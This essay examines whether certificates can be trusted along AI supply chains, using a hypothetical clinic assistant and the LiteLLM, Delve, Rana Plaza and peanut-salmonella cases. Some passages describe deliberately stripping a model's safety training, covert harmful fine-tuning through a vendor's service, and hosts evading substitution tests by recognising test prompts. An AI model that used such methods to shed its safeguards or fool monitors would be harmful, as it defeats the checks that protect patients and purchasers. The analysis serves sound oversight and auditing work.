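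In the most widely cited measurement, from mid-2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested nine commercial hosts that served four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could compare each host's answers with those of the original. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints tested followed a different distribution from the original's.

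Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used a cheaper test. He gave 165 models on OpenRouter trivial prompts, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100, and repeated each prompt up to 30 times in each of four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each model is biased towards different answers. One Qwen model answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The pattern of answers therefore works as a fingerprint. Bruckner measured the distance between fingerprints on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.14 between two batches from the same model, 0.23 between two hosts of the same model, and 0.46 between different models.

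Bruckner had enough data to compare 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. In ten pairs (29%), the two hosts were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He overstates this result when he writes that these hosts differ more than two distinct models typically do, because a typical pair of distinct models is 0.46 apart and the cut-off was lower. At least one pair did exceed that distance, as two hosts of a small Llama model were 0.72 apart. He also lists innocent explanations, including updated weights and authorised compression. His test covers one gateway and uses different models than the 2024 study did, so the fall from 35% to 29% doesn't show that hosts have become more faithful.

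Companies that host other firms' models also change what they serve over time. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues reported, 36 happened at these companies and 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which a builder might choose for their stability. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

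*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public notice confirms one of them. In January 2026 the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The host had announced the change, but a builder that missed the notice would have been running its product on a model it had not tested, under the old name.

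A host can also alter a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the number of tokens sent to nine endpoints with the number each host reported receiving. Five hosts reported extra tokens, which suggests that they had added hidden instructions. A standard test for model substitution flagged all five, although their models may have been genuine. This makes substitution harder to prove, but it doesn't help the clinic much, because hidden text could interfere with the builder's instructions whether or not the host substituted the model.

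The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to famous models and do not say where they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three such services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official endpoint and about 37% through all three resellers. Scores for harmful replies ranged from somewhat below the official figure to nearly double it. The study excluded official cloud hosts and gateways that disclose their routes, so these results are weak evidence about the clinic's usual supplier. They would matter if a supplier further up the chain had bought access from a reseller to save money.

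The studies of ordinary hosts compared outputs but did not test whether the altered models refused fewer dangerous requests or gave worse medical advice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* raises the possibility that compression affects safety. If a certificate names an exact model, a host could therefore breach it without harming any patient, and the clinic would learn from the breach only that the evidence behind the certificate no longer applied.

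Continuous monitoring is the obvious way to catch changes made after certification. Checking one endpoint every hour costs only about 14 cents a year with Chauvin and colleagues' method, and about 52 cents with the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which also works when a host doesn't disclose token probabilities. *Token Arena* (2026) describes a public scoreboard that compares hosts with the developer's own endpoint on 1,024 fixed prompts. A score of 99.5 or more out of 100 counts as faithful, a score from 95 up to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified. The scoreboard does not penalize hosts for compression that they disclose in the product's name.

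Such tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, that copy is the developer's own endpoint, which may also change, so an auditor would have to record the model's fingerprint during the audit. A host might also cheat by recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model, although Bruckner's everyday questions are hard to tell apart from ordinary traffic.

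Part-time substitution is harder to detect. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes permanent deviations from intermittent ones and from those that depend on how the host routes each request. Suppose a host switches to a cheaper model for the two busiest hours of every day. Chauvin and colleagues compare each 24 hourly readings with the next 24. Both sets would include the same two hours of substitution, so the comparison would show no change. A comparison with a fingerprint from the audit might detect it, but only if 2 readings in 24 were enough to shift the average. If the clinic is busiest when everyone else is, its patients would get the cheaper model more often than the testers would.

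### Fine-tuning by a downstream firm

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as the builder's sample messages, can accidentally weaken its safety behaviour. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this happened with ordinary, widely used training data, both in downloadable models and in models available only through an endpoint.

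Accidents like this can happen because fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's parameters slightly, including those behind its refusals, and training in one subject can affect answers in others. The builder would notice that the assistant had become more polite, but might not notice that it had also become more willing to suggest a dose. To catch that, the builder might need to rerun the developer's safety tests, and it may not have them.

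After certification, someone can deliberately undo a model's safety training. Williams and colleagues cite research that did this at fairly low cost while the model kept most of its abilities, and another experiment that covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service so that it acted on harmful instructions. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Williams and colleagues concede that verified cases of concrete harm from downstream changes are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The experiments show that an audit of the original model can't establish that a fine-tuned version is safe, but they don't show how often fine-tuned products go wrong in use.

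A certificate that names a model version does not cover a fine-tuned copy, so it gives the clinic no assurance about the only model it uses. An auditor could give more useful information by fine-tuning the developer's model on several harmless data sets, testing each result and reporting how much the refusals weakened. According to Williams and colleagues, some developers already experiment with modifications of this kind and leave a margin in their capability assessments for what others may do. The auditor's report would give the builder an idea of what to expect, but the builder would still have to test its own copy, because no auditor can try every set of clinic messages.

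### When a fine-tuner takes on the developer's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuners are expected to document their own changes, but the Act does not specify how large a change has to be to trigger this duty. Bertuzzi (June 2024), in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, read a passage in the Act's preamble to mean that anyone who altered a general-purpose model would have duties in proportion to the change. He doubted that the European Commission's AI Office could supervise so many firms.

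The European Commission has since issued guidelines that settle, for most companies that modify a model, whether they take on a developer's duties. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider of the model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The modifier must then provide documentation and meet the other provider duties for its modification. If the original model counted as posing systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties for such models.

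Few firms will come near the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, a firm modifying it would have to use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ to reach the threshold. If a typical fine-tuning job costs less than 1% of the original training, and cost is roughly proportional to computing, the job uses fewer than 10²⁴ operations. The clinic's builder would have to fine-tune the model at least 34 times to reach that total, and the guidelines don't specify whether separate rounds count together. Williams and colleagues report that the AI Office expects very few downstream firms to be in scope.

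There are good reasons for such a high threshold. A supplier with thirty employees cannot document how somebody else trained a model, and regulators could not read the files if it did. The AI Act also has other rules for the builder if its finished product counts as high-risk. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much safety is lost. Qi and colleagues accidentally weakened a model's safety with fine-tuning that used a small fraction of the original training's computing, while a firm could spend a third of that computing on improving a model's Finnish.

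If a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who should update the model's documentation. Orrick infers that the original developer stays responsible, even though it did not make the change and the Act does not require the modifier to tell the developer about it. There may be an exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name. Orrick advises developers to use contracts that require modifiers to report changes, allow audits, stay within agreed limits, and compensate the developer if their breach leads to a fine. These terms suit closed models, but a developer of an open-source model would have to be careful with them, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models require that anyone can modify the model freely, apart from reasonable safety restrictions.

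Williams and colleagues compare three possible government responses: regulating downstream firms directly, making developers responsible for limiting what those firms can do, or relying on voluntary guidance and the ordinary law of negligence. Direct regulation lets the authorities act against the firm that caused the problem, but there are thousands of these firms, many of them small, and some lack the access they would need to find out what they had broken. Placing duties on developers involves far fewer companies, but it works badly for models that anyone can download. It might also lead developers of closed models to ban modification altogether or to store customers' conversations for a long time.

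They recommend issuing guidance now, putting duties on developers, and watching for harm before regulating anyone further down the supply chain. If that regulation becomes necessary, they would cover a modifier only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier has either knowingly weakened its safeguards or has some other reason to think the result is unacceptably dangerous. The modifier would then have to register and show either that its version stays within the developer's safety argument or that it has dealt with the added risk.

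This would catch someone who strips out a model's refusals on purpose. It would probably miss the clinic's builder, which weakened them by accident and hasn't run tests that would reveal the problem. Voluntary guidance is more useful for that case. Williams and colleagues, for example, want developers to recommend tests for modified models, and builders to choose only models whose developers supply documentation. A purchaser could make both conditions of a contract without waiting for a regulator.

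### Records that stop at the original model

People who build software on existing models need records from the developer to know what to retest, but they don't always look for them. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 16 of these builders and a survey of 86 more, and compares their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. Most were well aware that models can leak data, invent facts or show bias, but their checks were often inadequate at the start of a project, when they chose the model. They blamed poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance. The study left out strictly safety-critical fields, where the law already demands more rigorous engineering, so builders of medical products may do better.

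A certificate for the original model is most useful when a builder is choosing between models, which is when these developers checked least. Once the product exists, its records may describe only the builder's own work and link to a page about the original model that the next firm in the chain may not open. Each round of modification can add another such link.

Tests cannot reliably establish a model's origin. Bruckner identified models' families correctly from their fingerprints 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One Nvidia model, documented as a descendant of Llama, resembled the Qwen models more than any Llama, presumably because heavy further training had overwritten the traces of its Llama origin. An endpoint that a vendor marketed as its own in-house model was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.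 A model's name and behaviour may therefore both mislead a certifier about who trained it, so only a record kept at each step can show whose audit applies.

### Added prompts, tools and autonomy

The builder can also change the assistant without any training, by rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to the clinic's appointment book or letting it act without approval. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques that improve a finished model without expensive retraining. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than using five times as much computation in training would have, and many raised them more than using twenty times as much would have. An auditor who tests the bare model may therefore be testing something considerably weaker than the product a skilled builder makes from it.

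Tools also make mistakes more serious. A model without tools that misreads "I can't make Tuesday any more" writes a confused reply, but an assistant that can edit the appointment book may cancel the wrong appointment, and the patient finds out when she arrives. The audit of the model may have counted this misreading as a minor language error.

Auditors cannot test every set-up. Suppose the builder offers six optional tools, three levels of autonomy and two models. Each clinic can switch each tool on or off, which makes 2⁶ × 3 × 2 = 384 possible assistants. At 3,000 test messages each, auditors would need more than a million messages. Testing only the version with all the tools is not enough, because one of the tools may alert a nurse, and a clinic that switches it off would have a more dangerous assistant.

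*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) suggests attaching certificates to individual agents. A certificate could state which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, how it handles sensitive information, and what it is capable of after modification. People or other software could check the certificate before dealing with the agent, much as a browser checks a website's, and the issuer could revoke it. Each running copy of an agent would have its own certificate, because two copies of the same model with different tools and memories may behave differently.

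Some of these claims are much easier to certify than others. A certifier can read a list of permissions, but it cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, and Chan and colleagues warn that certificates for such properties could give false confidence. They do not settle how to prove that a certificate belongs to a particular agent, or when to revoke it, since claims about future behaviour become less reliable the longer an agent runs. Anderljung co-wrote this paper, the article on downstream firms and the AAL proposal, so the three are not independent endorsements of the general approach.

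Combined with Brundage and colleagues' lapsing certificates, the proposal suggests what a useful certificate for the clinic's assistant might contain:

| Condition in the certificate | What would break it | Who could know at once | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model version | The developer withdraws it, or the gateway picks a substitute | Developer, host, gateway | The model's name, logged with every reply |
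| An uncompressed copy | The host compresses it | Host | A fingerprint recorded during the audit |
| The builder's fine-tuned file from a certain date | The builder trains it again | Builder | A digital signature on the file |
| Standing instructions, version 12 | The builder edits them, or the host adds text | Builder or host | A count of the tokens the host received |
| Two tools: read and move appointments | The builder adds a third | Builder, clinic | The list of permissions |
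| A nurse reads replies about symptoms | The clinic stops the review | Clinic | A log of approvals |

The clinic can directly observe failures in only the last two conditions, one of which depends on its own behaviour. A practice manager who switches off the nurse's review in a busy week breaks the certificate's conditions, just as a host does by compressing the model. Chan and colleagues propose an "oversight layer" that would help by flagging actions that need a person's approval and letting that person stop them. Its records would also show which agents have their actions rejected most often.

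The clinic can also test the whole assistant without knowing what anyone upstream has changed. Suppose its purchasing agent sends 100 new messages about chest pain every week, and the assistant normally fails to pass one in 100 to a nurse. If the agent raises the alarm at four or more failures, there will be a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If an upstream change raises the failure rate to 5 in 100, the test will catch it in about 74% of weeks, so very probably within two weeks. If the rate only doubles to 2 in 100, the test will catch it in about 14% of weeks, and detection will take about seven weeks on average.

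This is slow to detect small changes and cannot detect failures that nobody has thought of. It would also miss a substitute model that the gateway uses only at busy times, unless the agent sends its messages then. But it tests the combined work of all five firms, and one agent could do it for two hundred clinics. When the alarm sounds, the agent knows only that the assistant has become worse, and still has to ask the builder, the gateway, the host and the developer which of them changed something.

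## Certified suppliers that failed: LiteLLM and two older cases

LiteLLM is the kind of gateway that might connect the clinic's assistant to its models. Programmers install it as free software or pay the company behind it to run it for them. Early in 2026 the company displayed two security credentials, a SOC 2 report and a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It had obtained both through Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for audits. By the end of October, attackers had twice put password-stealing code into LiteLLM's releases.

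Both credentials concerned information security, not AI safety. The case is still relevant because LiteLLM's customers relied on its credentials without seeing the evidence, much as the clinic would with an AI certificate.

### The March attack

The LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua that checks software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM ran Trivy while preparing releases. After Aqua disclosed a breach on 1 March 2026, it replaced its passwords and keys, but not all at once, so an intruder with one working key could have collected the new ones. On 19 March attackers tampered with Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

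In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, admit to three weaknesses there. Every release stage shared one environment, the publishing passwords were permanently available in it, and nobody had pinned the version of Trivy. They believe the tampered scanner read the passwords. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched users' computers for passwords and access keys. A gateway is a useful target for attackers because it often holds the keys to a company's accounts with several AI developers.

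LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's (2026) alert to British health organisations gives three hours. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the code disrupted his machine. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were unaffected, as were users of its official packaged copy, which fixes the versions of its components.

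The LiteLLM failure also affected Mercor, which recruits experts who help train AI models for companies including OpenAI. At the start of April, Mercor confirmed a security incident and described itself as one of thousands of firms affected. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, credits TechCrunch with the first report. A hacking group, Lapsus\$, claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples. According to TechInformed, Mercor would not say whether the incident and the Lapsus\$ claim were connected, or whether anyone had taken data about its customers or contractors. Mercor bought gateway software and sold services to AI developers, so a failure in the middle of the supply chain could also affect the firms at the top.

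### The allegations against Delve

An anonymous blogger's account of Delve was already circulating five days before the attack on LiteLLM. The blogger, DeepDelver (2026), claims in *Delve* to work for one of Delve's customers. After a leak in December 2025, a few hundred customers received an email telling them that their confidential audit reports had been publicly accessible and alleging that the reports were fraudulent. Some of these customers compared what they knew.

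DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. Over six months, more than 99% of customers supposedly went through two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which DeepDelver accuses of signing whatever they received. Of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 were nearly identical apart from the customer's name, logo and signature, according to the allegations summarised in Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026).

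Delve says that it issues no reports, and that its software collects evidence for independent, accredited auditors chosen by customers. In April its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied that the audits were fake. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* quotes him as calling the episode an attack by somebody who bought the service under false pretences and took internal data. He also admitted that Delve "grew too fast", apologised to customers, and offered free repeat audits through a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations by late November 2026, so the conduct of Delve and the two audit firms remains in dispute.

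The identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems. Delve points out that every compliance platform uses policy templates, and two honest auditors who test the same control could describe it in the same words. The more serious claim is that somebody wrote the conclusions before the tests were done. Even if Kaushik's account of how the files got out is correct, it doesn't refute that claim.

According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for \$15,000 for SOC 2. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to \$6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole \$6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only \$30 an hour. DeepDelver's company signed anyway, and later adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. So if the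 account is true, DeepDelver's company had some idea of what it was buying, and the people misled were its own customers.

### A new report and a second attack

On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would redo its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM also hired Veria Labs to examine its code. LiteLLM (2026) credits Veria and independent researchers with a batch of fixes, including one for a critical flaw that let outsiders bypass the login when a customer had turned on a certain optional feature. On 8 September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced a new report "validated by an independent auditor". The announcement does not name the auditor or mention the ISO 27001 certificate that the company had also promised in March.

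Attackers struck again six weeks later, on 21 October. The attack was possible because, on 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM had made public a file containing the master key to an experimental internal platform. Colleagues noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it, as LiteLLM acknowledged in its own analysis, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October, an attacker used the key to gain control of the company's code.

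The attacker was also lucky with the timing. After March, LiteLLM had restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. At the start of the week of the attack, the team temporarily relaxed this rule so that two engineers could release daily fixes, according to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen credentials and approved it with another's. The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, though automated systems may account for many of those downloads.

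Since March, LiteLLM had also been digitally signing its packaged copies so that users could confirm where they came from. The signature did not help in October, because the company's own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Similarly, a signature on a model file would prove that the file came from the developer's system, but not who controlled that system.

### Were LiteLLM's credentials true?

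Nobody has publicly shown that LiteLLM's own reports were false. The allegations concern Delve's practice across hundreds of customers, and LiteLLM replaced its credentials without conceding that the old ones were flawed. The March attack doesn't prove the reports were false either, because attackers sometimes get past controls that work.

The October attack is more informative than the March one because attackers got in even though LiteLLM had a different compliance platform by then and a new auditor whose independence nobody has publicly questioned. So even if Delve's reports were fabricated, honest ones might not have prevented the March attack. But two attacks on one company are thin evidence, and an honest audit in 2025 might have given LiteLLM better habits sooner.

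### Did they cover what went wrong?

SOC 2's security criteria cover access to a firm's systems and changes to its software, so an auditor could ask about release passwords. But the firm writes its own controls to meet the criteria, and these need not restrict which programs can read the passwords. A carve-out would not necessarily have revealed the problem, since a firm may regard a scanner as an ordinary tool and leave it off the list of suppliers.

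A SOC 2 report also describes one particular system. The victims in March had installed LiteLLM's package from a public registry, and its hosted service was not affected. If the report covered only the hosted service, it could have been entirely accurate but irrelevant to the people whose passwords were stolen. LiteLLM shares its report on request, so a reader who saw only the logo could not tell which system the report covered.

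Part of the October problem arose too late for any auditor to find, because the company relaxed its release rule after the new report was out. The uncancelled key is harder to excuse. Suppose the auditor's period included June, LiteLLM had marked 40 keys for cancellation in that period, and the auditor sampled five of them. The chance of picking the one that nobody cancelled would be one in eight. The experimental platform may also have been outside the audit's scope.

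### Could anyone two links down have known?

A direct customer had some means of finding out. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a lawyers' commentary, suggests that buyers ask what a report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. Asking about scope might well have revealed a gap, but asking about changes would have uncovered the relaxed release rule only during a specific three-day period.

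Mercor's contractors were one link further down the supply chain and had no reason to know LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM also warned that other programs might have installed a malicious version for some people. People who don't know they depend on a supplier can't use its certificate to decide whether to rely on it.

The few hundred customers who received the December email knew that somebody had called their reports fraudulent. Passing this on would have cast doubt on the credentials they had just used to win business. LiteLLM's users could read the allegations from about 19 March, which gave them five days' warning.

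Looking at many reports together would have made a problem easier to spot. Mondaq's commentary remarks that "zero incidents" across hundreds of organisations should arouse curiosity. As an invented example, suppose that an honest auditor finds at least one exception in one report out of ten. The chance that 494 reports contain none is 0.9 to the power of 494, which is less than one in a billion billion. Even if only one honest report in a hundred contained an exception, the chance would be about 0.7%. A customer with a single clean report cannot make this calculation, but an accountancy body or a public registry that collected the results could.

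Users who had pinned an older version avoided both attacks without knowing anything about LiteLLM's auditors. Pinning protects against sudden bad changes but also delays security fixes. The clinic cannot do it alone, because its builder and the gateway choose the versions.

### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in the five clothing factories inside. Auditors had visited at least two of those factories under the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a programme through which European importers check working conditions at their suppliers. The auditors checked things such as pay, working hours and fire precautions, but not whether the building was structurally sound, which takes a structural engineer to assess.

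The building's owner had added floors without proper permission, and the factories ran heavy generators on the upper floors. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse. A bank and some shops on the lower floors kept their staff away, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside.

The programme said in its defence that its audits did not cover the structure of buildings. That may be correct, but a shopper in Europe who heard that a factory had passed a "social audit" would probably have assumed the building was safe to work in. Labour-rights groups have also complained that one audit report described the construction as good, which would make the report false as well as narrow.

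Later that year clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Its engineers inspected more than a thousand factory buildings in the first round and found tens of thousands of hazards. Social auditors had been visiting largely the same kinds of factory for years.

### Peanut Corporation of America

Salmonella in peanut products from Peanut Corporation of America sickened more than 700 people in the United States in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. An auditor from AIB, a food-inspection body that began as the American Institute of Baking, had rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in 2008. The company paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. The auditor usually worked with fresh produce and reportedly did not know that peanuts could carry salmonella.

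The company knew from repeated laboratory results that its products contained salmonella, and it shipped them anyway, sometimes with false test certificates. A court later sentenced its former president to 28 years in prison. The auditor was not required to test the peanuts, and a plant can easily mislead an auditor who relies on paperwork by falsifying it. But government inspectors who came after the outbreak found a leaking roof and mould, which an auditor could have noticed without laboratory tests.

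Kellogg bought from the plant on the basis of its AIB rating, which came from an auditor paid by the supplier. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the supplier's plants some years earlier and refused to buy. Both companies had reason to care about salmonella, but Nestlé's second-party check worked better here than the third-party audit because its inspectors answered to the firm that would have to recall the biscuits.

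### False, out of scope or out of date

A certificate can fail because what it certified was never true, because it did not cover what went wrong, or because the facts changed after the audit. Real cases often involve more than one of these.

| Case | False | Out of scope | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Alleged of Delve's reports in general, not established | Quite likely, if the report left out the free package or the release passwords | No sign of it |
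| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No sign of it | Possibly, for the experimental platform | Yes, the release rule changed after the report |
| Rana Plaza | Disputed | Yes, nobody checked the structure | Slightly, since the cracks appeared the day before |
| Peanut Corporation of America | Yes, the plant was not "superior" | Partly, since the audit required no salmonella test | Probably not, since the contamination was older than the 2008 audit |

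The distinction matters because one remedy can't replace another. Random assignment of auditors, which worked in Gujarat, might have produced a more honest report on the peanut plant. At Rana Plaza, it could have produced an honest report on pay and fire exits, but the building would still have collapsed. Monitoring would have been the right remedy for LiteLLM's relaxed release rule, but only if the monitor was honest.

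An AI certificate can fail in the same ways. It would be false if the certifier reported sending 3,000 test messages but sent only 30. It would be out of scope if the gateway's substitute model had answered the patient, and out of date if the developer had replaced the model since the audit. A bad reply to a patient would look the same to the clinic in all three cases.

### What a list of failures leaves out

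These cases were chosen because they failed, as were most others in the literature on certification, such as the French breast-implant maker PIP. They therefore don't show that certificates are worthless. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 suppliers have a certificate, and that in a given year attackers breach 2% of the certified suppliers and 5% of the others. That makes 18 certified victims and 5 uncertified ones. Certified suppliers would then make up 78% of the victims, even though they were less than half as likely to be breached.

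Those figures would not show that certification works either, because careful firms may be more willing to seek a certificate and might have had fewer breaches even without one. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence on this point than any number of disasters, because it had a comparison group.

Lists of failures also overrepresent visible ones. Investigators can trace a salmonella outbreak to one plant, and a collapsed building is obvious. If an AI assistant tells one patient in a thousand to wait when she should go to hospital, each case may look like bad luck, and the assistant's certification might never be listed as a failure.

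For information security, at least, a fairer comparison would be between Delve's hundreds of customers and customers of similar size and type on other compliance platforms. If Delve's customers had no more breaches over several years, either the allegations are exaggerated or a genuine SOC 2 report does little to prevent breaches. If they had many more, the audit itself probably matters. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

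## How the gains are divided between developers, intermediaries and users

LiteLLM had a new SOC 2 report less than six months after the March attack, so it presumably expected the report to earn back its cost. A certificate can earn back its cost in several ways, only one of which depends on anyone becoming safer.

### Ways a certificate can pay

If two builders offer the clinic similar assistants and only one is certified, the certified builder may be able to charge a little more. It may also be able to sell to customers that would otherwise refuse it, such as a hospital group that rejects any supplier without a SOC 2 report, regardless of price.

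A certificate can also reduce repeated checks. Suppose 200 clinics each spend \$2,000 of staff time questioning one developer, and the developer spends \$1,000 answering each clinic, for a total of \$600,000. If the developer buys a \$60,000 certificate that lets both sides skip half of this work, the clinics save \$200,000 and the developer saves \$100,000, or \$40,000 after paying the certifier. Until something went wrong, both sides would save just as much even if the certifier had hardly examined anything.

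The firm may also have fewer accidents, because it fixed something to pass. Patients care most about this, but it may be the firm's weakest reason to pay for certification, since accidents are rare and much of the harm falls on other people.

### Hidden quality and the certifier's share

A numerical example illustrates Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons". Suppose three builders sell assistants that are worth \$10,000, \$20,000 and \$30,000 a year to a clinic and cost \$8,000, \$16,000 and \$24,000 a year to run. Clinics can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value, \$20,000. The best builder would lose \$4,000 a year at that price, so it leaves. The average value of the other two is \$15,000, which doesn't cover the middle builder's costs, so it leaves too. Only the worst assistant stays on the market, although the other two were also worth more than they cost to run.

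A certifier that revealed each developer's quality could bring the better developers back into the market. But a certifier is also a business, and it chooses how much to reveal. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains.

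The three builders illustrate this if their running costs are close to zero, so that they all stay in business at any price. Suppose clinics assume that an assistant without a certificate is the worst one, worth \$10,000. If the certifier publishes exact results, the middle builder will pay up to \$10,000 for a certificate and the best up to \$20,000, so a single fee can bring in at most \$20,000 in total. The certifier earns more by giving all three the same certificate. Clinics then pay \$20,000 for any certified assistant, so each builder, including the worst, will pay nearly \$10,000 to be certified. The certifier collects nearly \$30,000, and clinics learn nothing from the certificates. If a fourth assistant were worse than useless, the certifier would have a reason to exclude it, which would create a minimum standard.

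If better assistants cost more to run, as in Akerlof's model, a certifier that revealed nothing would drive careful developers away. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) allows for costs that depend on quality. In its model, a profit-maximising certifier still lets only some sellers learn their quality and gives buyers only part of the information. A clinic that sees no certificate then can't tell whether the assistant failed a test or was never tested.

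In practice, certifiers often reveal little. According to *Coarse Grades*, organisations that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. Similarly, the voluntary Energy Star label in the United States shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. One advantage of coarse labels is that more developers may apply, because a developer with a middling result would rather display "pass" than "61 out of 100".

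Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This result is less reassuring for AI, because the certifiers in his model decide how much to reveal but don't lie, whereas the auditors in Gujarat reported false readings to keep their clients. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers also have little room to compete on disclosure, since they all issue the same kind of certificate.

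### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how the cost of safety is shared along the chain. One provider, which corresponds to the developer, sells access to its model to at least two firms that compete with one another, as application builders do. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The decisions come in this order:

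1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, for example by collecting extra training data.
2. Each firm negotiates its access fee with the provider separately.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices follow from demand.

Tsoy measures safety spending in training examples. If the provider uses n examples and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's product is as safe as if the firm had used k + n^ρ examples itself. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data suits the firm's task. If ρ is 0.5, 400 examples from the provider improve a firm's safety only as much as 20 of the firm's own. But every firm gets this benefit, so with 50 firms the provider's 400 examples replace 1,000 that the firms would otherwise have to supply between them.

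The provider may still spend too little. Suppose there are 50 firms, ρ is 0.5, an example costs 1 whoever collects it, and each firm wants its product to reach a safety level of 40. The provider charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each firm. Tsoy's formulas then give these results:

| | The provider maximises its own profit | The provider spends what is best for all the firms together |
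|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 156 | 625 |
| What they are worth to each firm | 12.5 | 25 |
| Each firm's own examples | 27.5 | 15 |
| Examples collected by everyone | 1,531 | 1,375 |
| Safety of each finished product | 40 | 40 |

The provider stops at 156 examples because it pays for all of them but recovers only half of the firms' savings through higher fees. The 50 firms would gain if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates alone. Charging by the token makes the shortfall worse, because it discourages firms from using the model and brings the provider less profit.

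Users are no worse off in this example because each firm makes up the difference, so the underinvestment only wastes money. Underinvestment can affect users if there are so many firms that the provider supplies all the safety training and no firm adds to it. Tsoy also finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, since each takes sales from its rivals when its own accident costs fall.

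The effects of a minimum standard depend on who has to meet it. If an auditor required the provider to use 625 examples, each firm would cut its own from 27.5 to 15, and the products' safety would stay at 40. The provider would spend 469 more and recover about 313 in fees, so it would lose 156, while the firms would gain about 312 in total. The products would become safer only if the provider had to use more than 1,600 examples, about ten times as many as it would choose itself. Tsoy warns that too strict a standard could drive the provider out of the market.

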